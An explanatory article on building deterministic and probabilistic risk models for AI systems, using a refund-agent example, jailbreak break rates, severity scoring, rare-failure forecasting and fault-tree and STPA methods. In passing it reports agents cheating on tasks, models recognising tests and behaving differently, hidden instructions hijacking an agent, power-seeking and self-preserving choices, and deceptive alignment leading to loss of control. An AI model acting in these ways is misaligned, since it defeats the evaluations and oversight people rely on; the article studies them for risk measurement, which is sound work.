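# Quantifying hazards from AI systems: deterministic and probabilistic risk models

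## What a risk model contains

A risk model of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured account of how something dangerous about the system could cause damage, with an estimate of how large the damage would be, how likely it is, or both. Engineers have built such models for nuclear power plants since the 1970s, but their use for AI is recent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that specialists do not yet agree on the state of the art. They also point out that most risk models would have to cover the whole AI system, including the tools and interfaces around the AI model, because this surrounding software partly determines what harm the model can do.

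Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that one of the first things the Society for Risk Analysis did was set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that authors define the word however they liked, as long as they explained what they meant.

### Hazard, scenario, harm and risk

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, to handle refunds. The agent receives 2,400 fraudulent claims a year. In tests it wrongly approves 2% of such claims, and a second check misses 10% of fraudulent claims. Each successful fraud costs the retailer $5,000, and a cap limits payouts to $50,000 a day.

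A hazard is a source of possible harm. In the retailer's case, the hazard is the agent's tendency to approve claims it should refuse. Other hazards are capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Harm is the damage that results. An analyst counts it in a stated unit, such as dollars for the retailer or perhaps deaths for a system that could help someone make a weapon. A scenario is an ordered chain of events from one hazard, or one initiating event, to one harm. For the retailer, a fraudster submits a claim, the agent approves it, the second check misses it, and the retailer pays. The second check and the cap are safeguards, which are measures that can stop a scenario or reduce its harm.

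Risk, unlike hazard, includes the likelihood of harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean, which is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it. A person who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a person who crosses it on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. They express this loosely as risk = hazard / safeguards to show that more safeguards reduce a risk but never bring it to zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

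Their formal definition starts from three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, how bad are the consequences?

A set of answers forms a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. In Kaplan's own illustration the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the damage is $100,000, two injuries, some environmental trouble and a dented reputation. The risk is the complete set of triplets, with one for every scenario:

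R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Current definitions are similar to this one. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based, uses almost the same wording.

Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to multiply a scenario's probability by its damage and call the product the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same product as a certain loss of $1,000, and few firms would treat the two alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly objects that the product, or expected value, is useful to someone who cares about average losses but not enough for someone averse to risk, who gives extreme losses more weight. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows the chance of losing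 at least $10,000, at least $1 million, and so on. To build it, they sort the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that are at least that bad. A single number is easier to compare with a limit, though, and expected values remain common in work on AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), for example, converts AI companies' differing cyber thresholds into a common unit, expected harm.

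One objection to any such definition is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics raised it against the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large probabilistic study of nuclear accidents, because they worried about accidents that its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a row to the table for "other" scenarios. The analyst estimates the probability of that row from the available evidence, which always includes the fact that no such accident has happened yet. They add that the objection applies equally to the alternatives to building reactors. The "other" row is harder to fill in for AI, because a newly released system lacks the evidence that decades of reactor operation without a surprise provide. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can specify and bound many of the ways in which a reactor fails, but cannot do so for a general-purpose AI system,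 which works in open-ended settings.

### Why a capability score is not a risk

Most published attempts to estimate the risks of AI only measure what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score should be an input to a risk model. The risk model's output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

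A high score on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security exercises, is evidence that a model can carry out some steps of an attack, but it gives no information about who will use the model or against what targets. Company safety thresholds often have the same gap, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). It is unclear whether a model counts as able to attack a well-defended target when a novice uses it, or only when an expert does.

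The score also does not reflect a model's safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) converts scores on Cybench and another benchmark into risk estimates by separately assuming that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities. They might have gained this access by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The assumption will be fair for some systems and too pessimistic for others.

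The arithmetic in Anterola and colleagues shows where capability enters and what else has to enter with it. For each type of attack, their expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. What remains is the uplift, the part that is due to AI assistance. They then multiply by a factor for the way in which the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights, since users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safety features. The factor's values are the authors' own illustrations, so the resulting dollar figures deserve little trust. The structure is sound, however, and on it a single model with a single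 score has several different risks, depending on its release.

This also explains how a model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without yet triggering Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues observe. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm at severe scale.

The refund agent's 2% has the same limits as a benchmark score. The retailer would measure 2% in its tests whether it received three fraudulent claims a year or 2,400, and whether or not it had a second check.

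Low scores are a partial exception. If a model cannot perform a necessary step, the attacker's identity and the strength of the safeguards matter much less. But this inference holds only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability and the model did not perform below its ability in the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk.

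### Two kinds of uncertainty

An estimate of risk depends on what the person making it knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Unaware of the snake, he would have said that reaching into the mailbox was safe. Anyone who knew about it would have disagreed, and both answers would have been reasonable given each person's evidence. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that two rational observers with identical evidence should arrive at the same risk. People assessing AI systems seldom have identical evidence, because developers can examine their models in ways that outside researchers cannot.

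Some uncertainty would remain even if everyone shared all their information. Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, but nobody can say which face will come up. This is aleatory variability, the variation in outcomes that remains even when one knows the probabilities. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More evidence, such as a few hundred throws, could reduce it.

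AI agents show aleatory variability because the models inside them choose their words partly at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that might approve a refund request on three attempts and deny the identical request on two. To measure this variability, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had each of 18 models attempt 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.5% of the tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%, so its results varied on about 78%. Part of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies could also differ between attempts. Testers usually deal with variability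 by running each task repeatedly, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises more runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. Testers can learn from repeated runs how often an agent fails at a task, but not whether it will fail next time.

Epistemic uncertainty arises, for example, when models can distinguish a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues found has become more common. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the measured failure rate could be wrong by an unknown amount. Running the same test another thousand times would not help, but records of the model's behaviour in real use might. Touzet and colleagues trace much of the remaining epistemic uncertainty about AI to the shortage of historical data and to the fact that training produces a model's inner workings, so no engineer has a blueprint of them.

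The refund agent's 2% involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even if the true rate were exactly 2%, the number of wrongly approved claims would vary by chance from year to year. The retailer also doesn't know that the true rate is 2%, since real fraudsters can learn from their failures and send claims unlike any in the tests. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two by using "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials, which one could in principle count, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. An analyst can spread probability over the possible frequencies, giving some weight to 1%, more to 2% and some to 5%. Each possible set of frequencies yields its own risk curve, so the full answer is a family of curves, and a wider spread between them means the analyst is less certain of the frequencies.

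### Two frameworks

Deterministic analysis checks whether a system stays within a fixed limit, the acceptance criterion, in a small number of severe cases, without considering how likely those cases are. The analyst chooses the cases and makes pessimistic assumptions about each, and the result is a pass or a fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally regulated this way, asking what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, according to its *Risk Assessment in Regulation*. The NRC's glossary entry *Deterministic (probabilistic)* describes the cases as a "bounding subset" of accident sequences, which means that regulators pick them in advance to be at least as bad as the accidents they represent. The refund agent's owner could set aside the 2% and the 10%, imagine a day on which the agent approves every fraudulent claim and the second check catches none, and ask whether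 the cap would still hold the loss to an amount the business can bear.

Probabilistic modelling, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the likelihood and size of harm over many scenarios. The analyst tries to include every credible scenario, mild or severe, and replaces pessimistic assumptions with best estimates. The result is a distribution of harm, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. The NRC now asks how likely an accident is alongside its older questions. For the refund agent, the analysis would combine the 2,400 claims, the two error rates and the cost of each fraud. The retailer would also need to know whether the second check still misses only 10% of the claims that fooled the agent, and it doesn't have that information. The miss rate could be higher for those claims, because a forged receipt that fools the agent may well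 fool the second check too.

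## Measuring the hazard

The retailer's 2% came from tests, and a risk model of any AI system needs a similar number near the start of each scenario. Testers usually get this number by scoring the system on hard tasks, comparing what people achieve with and without it, trying to break through its safeguards, or counting how often it misbehaves in ordinary work. These methods give results in different units, and no result can substitute for another.

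### Capability benchmarks

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program can grade, and a model's score is the share of tasks it completes. Benchmarks cost little to run and test every model on the same tasks. In a risk model, the score serves as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence of something harder to observe, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. Specialists still have to judge what chance a given score corresponds to.

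A score leaves out users, targets and safeguards, and it is also an imperfect measure of capability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one benchmark may reflect several abilities at once. A model might fail a security exercise because it cannot find the flaw in the software or because it loses track of a long task. An attacker could make up for poor tracking by supervising the model. Murray and colleagues also warn that an ability of little concern on its own may become dangerous when combined with another ability or a tool. Testers who run a separate benchmark for each ability will miss these combinations.

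The score also depends on how testers count successes. In Li and colleagues' repeated runs, Qwen3.8-27B scores 89% if at least one success in 20 tries is enough and 11% if it has to succeed every time. For a hazard such as finding flaws in software, the higher figure usually matters more, because an attacker can try again and discard the failures. The lower figure is more useful to the refund agent's owner, who pays for every failure.

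### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without AI, then compare the two groups' success rates. The result is expressed as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. It fits easily into a risk model because the group without AI provides the baseline that the analyst has to subtract.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, who worked in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. Their tasks together resembled reconstructing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on cell culture (68.8% against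 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Those workflow percentages represent about nine people in total, enough to reveal only a very large effect. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold uplift is therefore very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a doubling is quite possible and would matter in a risk model.

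Murray and colleagues describe how other researchers use such a result to estimate risk. Righetti and Halstead start from a hypothetical finding, such as that AI raises the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. The trial alone cannot provide this estimate, because its volunteers are not terrorists and no experiment on them shows how many people would attempt an attack. Trials are also slow, so many people have moved on to newer models by the time the results appear.

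### Red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak, and the usual unit is the break rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, listed these results in early December 2026:

| Model (report date) | Chemical misuse, break rate | Biological misuse, break rate | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
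|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November 2026) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (18 November 2026) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, but attackers can make many attempts. If each has the same chance *p* of success and they are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1.4%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 5.7%, this takes about 12 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a bad technique may fail every time and a developer may close the account of someone who keeps trying. The calculation still shows why a low break rate offers little protection when attackers can retry freely.

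The rate also depends heavily on who is attacking. Gray Swan ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who broke nothing, or the skilled ones. A risk model needs a separate rate for each kind of attacker in its scenarios.

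Some testers use other units. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, compares a model's safety score with and without an attack. In MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack, and the average fall was 19.81 points. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the dollar cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is useful in a risk model because an analyst can compare it with the budgets of different attackers, but it can fall sharply as soon as someone publishes the technique.

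A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on break rate alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also counts whether models answer harmless questions. A break also doesn't always give the attacker anything useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* trained models to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and then applied eight jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An analyst who treats every break as competent help will overstate the harm, perhaps by a lot.

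### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Break rates give trivial and disastrous jailbreaks the same weight. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, proposed a severity scale in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale grades a jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

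The AI company Anthropic had published its own draft in mid-2026, for cybersecurity only, and its rules show how scoring of this kind works. The assessor gives the jailbreak points on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many distinct tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
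- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the points and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The assessor may raise this level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The gain would have been large then, because no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

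The result ranks jailbreaks but does not measure harm. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below but does not say how many times. Adding points makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. But this holds only if a point represents the same factor on every axis, which nobody has shown. To use a level in a risk model, an analyst would still have to estimate how many people will use the jailbreak and how much harm each use will cause.

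### Harmful behaviour in ordinary use

Many hazards don't require an attacker. An agent may cheat on a task, delete the wrong files or approve a false claim even though its user doesn't want it to. The measure for these hazards is the share of tasks, conversations or working hours in which the behaviour occurs. For example, the right-hand column of the table above shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for which Gray Swan published a report on 12 November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

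The average still depends on which 25 scenarios the testers wrote. A developer can instead sample real conversations and have a classifier, a program that labels text, flag the bad ones. When the behaviour is rare, the classifier's errors become the main problem. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10 of every million conversations, and the classifier catches nine of those but also flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It will flag about 1,009 conversations per million, and only 9 of those flags will be correct. Treating the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 100, so people have to check the flagged conversations. They should also check a sample of the unflagged ones to learn what the classifier missed.

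### What a clean record proves

Suppose the retailer tested its agent on 500 fraudulent claims and the agent approved 10. The estimated error rate is then 2%, but true rates from roughly 1% to just under 4% fit the result reasonably well. Over 2,400 claims a year, that range means between about 24 and nearly 90 wrong approvals.

If the agent had approved none of them, the measured rate would be zero, and nobody should believe that the true rate is zero. How high could it be? Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

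(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in 500 claims, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. To show that a rate is below one in a million, testers need 3/0.000001, or about three million, tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so they need about 4.7 million tests in all.

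This standard is demanding but not absurd for a widely used model. AI models handle billions of queries a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean at least a thousand failures daily. Other industries set stricter limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that conditions which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this from flight data alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a condition, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

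The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three million tests might consist of 3,000 different situations with 1,000 repeats of each. If the model always fails in some situations and never fails in the rest, the repeats add no information. The effective sample size is then 3,000, and the model could still fail in up to one in a thousand situations.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

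Few developers can run three million realistic tests of every behaviour they worry about. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, propose sampling many answers to each query to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer, which shows only whether the model failed that time. Queries that the model nearly always refuses often have small elicitation probabilities above zero. The forecast ranks queries by elicitation probability and is based on how the probabilities increase towards the top of the ranking.

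The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set, say 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer query, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert its score back into a probability.

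The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, which produces the straight line.

Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the Gumbel assumption, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast is therefore about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000, both well above any probability seen in the test.

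From these forecasts an analyst can also work out the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model responds once to each of *n* queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one bad answer can be high even when every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

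To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the worst query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are less safe here than ones that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

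The predicted probability for the worst query was off by an average factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, though the large misses were mostly between tiny probabilities. Most of these experiments also tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller trial with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Those forecasts were off by only 0.05 on average, but they covered multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does when it can act.

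The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and attackers who learn from their failures will break that assumption. The forecasts also reached at most a thousand times beyond the test set, while a model that answers billions of queries needs a far longer extension. Because the line is fitted to ten points, its slope may be slightly wrong, and the resulting forecast error grows the further the line is extended. The forecasts can still give developers early warning of a failure, but they do not replace the three million clean tests as proof that a rate is below one in a million.

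*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to estimate the chance that at least one of *n* new queries will exceed a chosen level of danger. If *F* is the share of all queries at or below that level, this chance is 1 − Fⁿ. When one query in 10,000 exceeds the level, 30,000 queries bring the chance to 95%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule.

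### What weakens the measurements

A benchmark is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it. If two models both solve all 40 exercises in Cybench, testers cannot tell from the result which is more dangerous. By the 3/n rule, they cannot even conclude that either model would fail fewer than about 7% of similar exercises. The effect on a risk model is easy to miss. The risk estimate rises with the score until the score reaches 100%, then stays the same however capable the next model is. Testers can write harder tasks, but specialists then have to judge again what probability each new score corresponds to.

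Low scores can understate the hazard, because testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do, and users of an open-weight model can train it further. In August 2025 OpenAI therefore trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before measuring it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. This is much better evidence than a low score from the ordinary model, though a more skilled team might have trained a more capable version. An analyst can also use the result as a severe case in a deterministic analysis.

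Test cases may also differ from real ones, and Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory results can show with certainty how a model will interact with users and other models. A failure rate is an average over a mixture of cases, so it can change when the mixture changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 90% of the retailer's test claims were plain lies, of which the agent approved 0.5%, and 10% came with forged receipts, of which it approved 15.5%. The average is 2%. If fraudsters notice that forged receipts work better and use them in 40% of real fraudulent claims, the rate rises to 6.5%. Testers can report a separate rate for each type of case so that analysts can change the weights later, but reweighting can't account for types of fraud that were missing from the tests.

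Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. In a technical report of April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum already expected that developers would increasingly have to consider capabilities that undermine the assessments themselves. A small extension of the 3/n rule shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only (1 − r)n of the tests then carry any information, and the bound after a clean record becomes

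p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

At *r* = 90% the bound is ten times higher, so three million clean tests show only that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. As *r* approaches 100%, the tests place no limit on the rate. Extrapolation has the same problem, because the elicitation probabilities it starts from would come from the same recognised tests. Testers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so their estimate of *r* could be too low.

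## Building scenarios from hazard to harm

A measured failure rate is useful in a risk model only if the analyst can say how a failure would lead to harm. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario must state the hazard or initiating event, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could stop them, and the final harm. Deterministic and probabilistic models both depend on such scenarios. If analysts overlook one, a deterministic analysis will not test it, however severe it is, and a probabilistic model will leave its risk out of the total.

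Engineers have several techniques for building scenarios, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

### Working back from a harm

Fault tree analysis starts with the harm, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the top event. The analyst writes the harm's immediate causes below it, then the causes of those, and stops at basic events that need no further explanation. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

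For the refund agent, take as the top event that the retailer pays a fraudulent refund. A small tree might look like this:

- The retailer pays a fraudulent refund if
  - a thief with a stolen staff login issues the refund directly, OR
  - both of the following happen:
    - the agent approves a fraudulent claim, because it believes a false story OR because instructions hidden in the claim take control of it, AND
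    - the second check lets the claim through, because it misses the lie OR because staff have switched it off to clear a backlog.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary, so that removing any one of them would prevent the harm. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst works down from the top. An OR gate splits the list into separate sets, and an AND gate joins events into one set. The stolen login forms a set of its own. The AND gate pairs each of the two ways to get past the agent with each of the two ways to get past the second check, which gives four more:

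1. stolen login
2. false story, and the check misses the lie
3. false story, and the check is off
4. hidden instructions, and the check misses the lie
5. hidden instructions, and the check is off

Sets with a single event deserve attention first, because that event can cause the harm without any other safeguard failing. For example, even if the retailer improved its agent, someone with a stolen password could still take its money.

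Now suppose the agent and the second check use the same software to read receipts, and the software accepts a certain kind of forgery. The forgery then belongs on both sides of the AND gate. Because it can get past both safeguards by itself, it forms a sixth minimal cut set with only one member, and the second check adds no protection against it. NASA gives a similar warning about cut sets made up of identical valves, since one manufacturing defect could disable them all. Engineers call such a shared factor a common cause.

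To prevent the harm, the retailer has to break every cut set. That means securing its logins, fixing the receipt reader, and closing either both routes past the agent or both routes past the second check.

NASA stresses that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Each event in the tree either happens or doesn't, so a safeguard that partly works is awkward to represent. The tree itself contains no numbers, but an analyst can add them later and calculate a probability for the top event.

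### Working forward from a cause

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose a gang submits 40 fraudulent refund claims in one day, each for $5,000 and all with the same forged receipt. To keep the tree small, assume that each safeguard stops either the whole batch or none of it, and that no honest customer claims a refund that day.

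| Agent | Second check | Daily cap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | not needed | not needed | $0 |
| approves | catches the fraud | not needed | $0 |
| approves | misses the fraud | holds | $50,000 |
| approves | misses the fraud | fails | $200,000 |

Three yes-or-no branches could give eight paths, but a path ends as soon as a safeguard stops the fraud, so only four remain. The cap appears here and not in the fault tree because it cannot prevent a fraudulent payment, only limit the total. According to Touzet and colleagues, analysts typically combine the two techniques, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to work out how each safeguard could fail.

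A bow-tie diagram shows a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards on both sides. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. One cause is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and one preventive safeguard is red-teaming. The consequences include the agent acquiring new resources, and the safeguards on that side include a shutdown plan. The layout makes it easy to notice when nearly all the safeguards are on the left, where they are of no use once control is lost.

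Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) also works forward, but one component at a time. For each part of the system, the analyst writes down how it could fail, why, what would follow and what could prevent it. An extended version ranks the failures by combining scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The method makes analysts look at dull components, such as a receipt reader, that they might otherwise skip. But it handles combinations of failures poorly. In the refund system, "accepts a false story" and "misses the lie" would be in separate rows with nothing connecting them.

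AI models also fit this method badly because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and look up how often each one fails. An analyst studying an AI model usually has to treat the whole model as one component with a long and uncertain list of failure modes.

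### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, raises a more basic objection to building scenarios out of failures. Accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. John Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. In the most likely reconstruction, the lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt made sensors in the legs send a brief touchdown signal, which the software stored. At 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown signals, so it shut down the engines, as its specification required on touchdown. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

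The refund system could suffer the same kind of accident. Suppose the warehouse marks a parcel as returned when someone scans its label, and the agent has instructions to refund every returned parcel. A fraudster sends back an empty box. The scan is accurate, the agent follows its instructions, the second check confirms the scan, and the retailer refunds goods it never got back. An analyst who asked only how each component could fail might miss this scenario.

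Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is to draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers (people or software) give commands and receive feedback. The analyst then goes through the commands and looks for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types:

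- a controller does not give a command that safety requires;
- it gives an unsafe command;
- it gives a command too early or too late;
- it stops a command too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might act in this way. Often its process model, the representation it has of what it controls, is wrong. In the empty-box case, the agent issues the refund too early because, in its process model, a scanned label proves that the goods are back. The remedy is to constrain the system so that it issues no refund until someone has opened the parcel.

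*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies commands with the wrong timing or duration as particularly hard to deal with, because AI systems can act much faster than the people supervising them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer whose coding agents work on the company's own software. In their model of the company, which they built from public documents, monitoring runs about 30 minutes behind the agent, so a correct decision to stop the agent could come too late. The documents also name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a real company may well have someone who can, but outsiders cannot check.

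Defenders of fault trees can reasonably reply to Leveson that an analyst can add an interaction to a tree once someone has found it. NASA's handbook allows a tree to include human errors, software errors and "any other pertinent events". For the lander, "the legs trigger the sensors as they unfold" and "the software keeps the early touchdown signal" would go under an AND gate. For the retailer, "a fraudster posts an empty box" and "the agent pays before inspection" would form a new cut set. The tree can then show how the interaction combines with other events, and an analyst can estimate the interaction's probability, which STPA does not provide.

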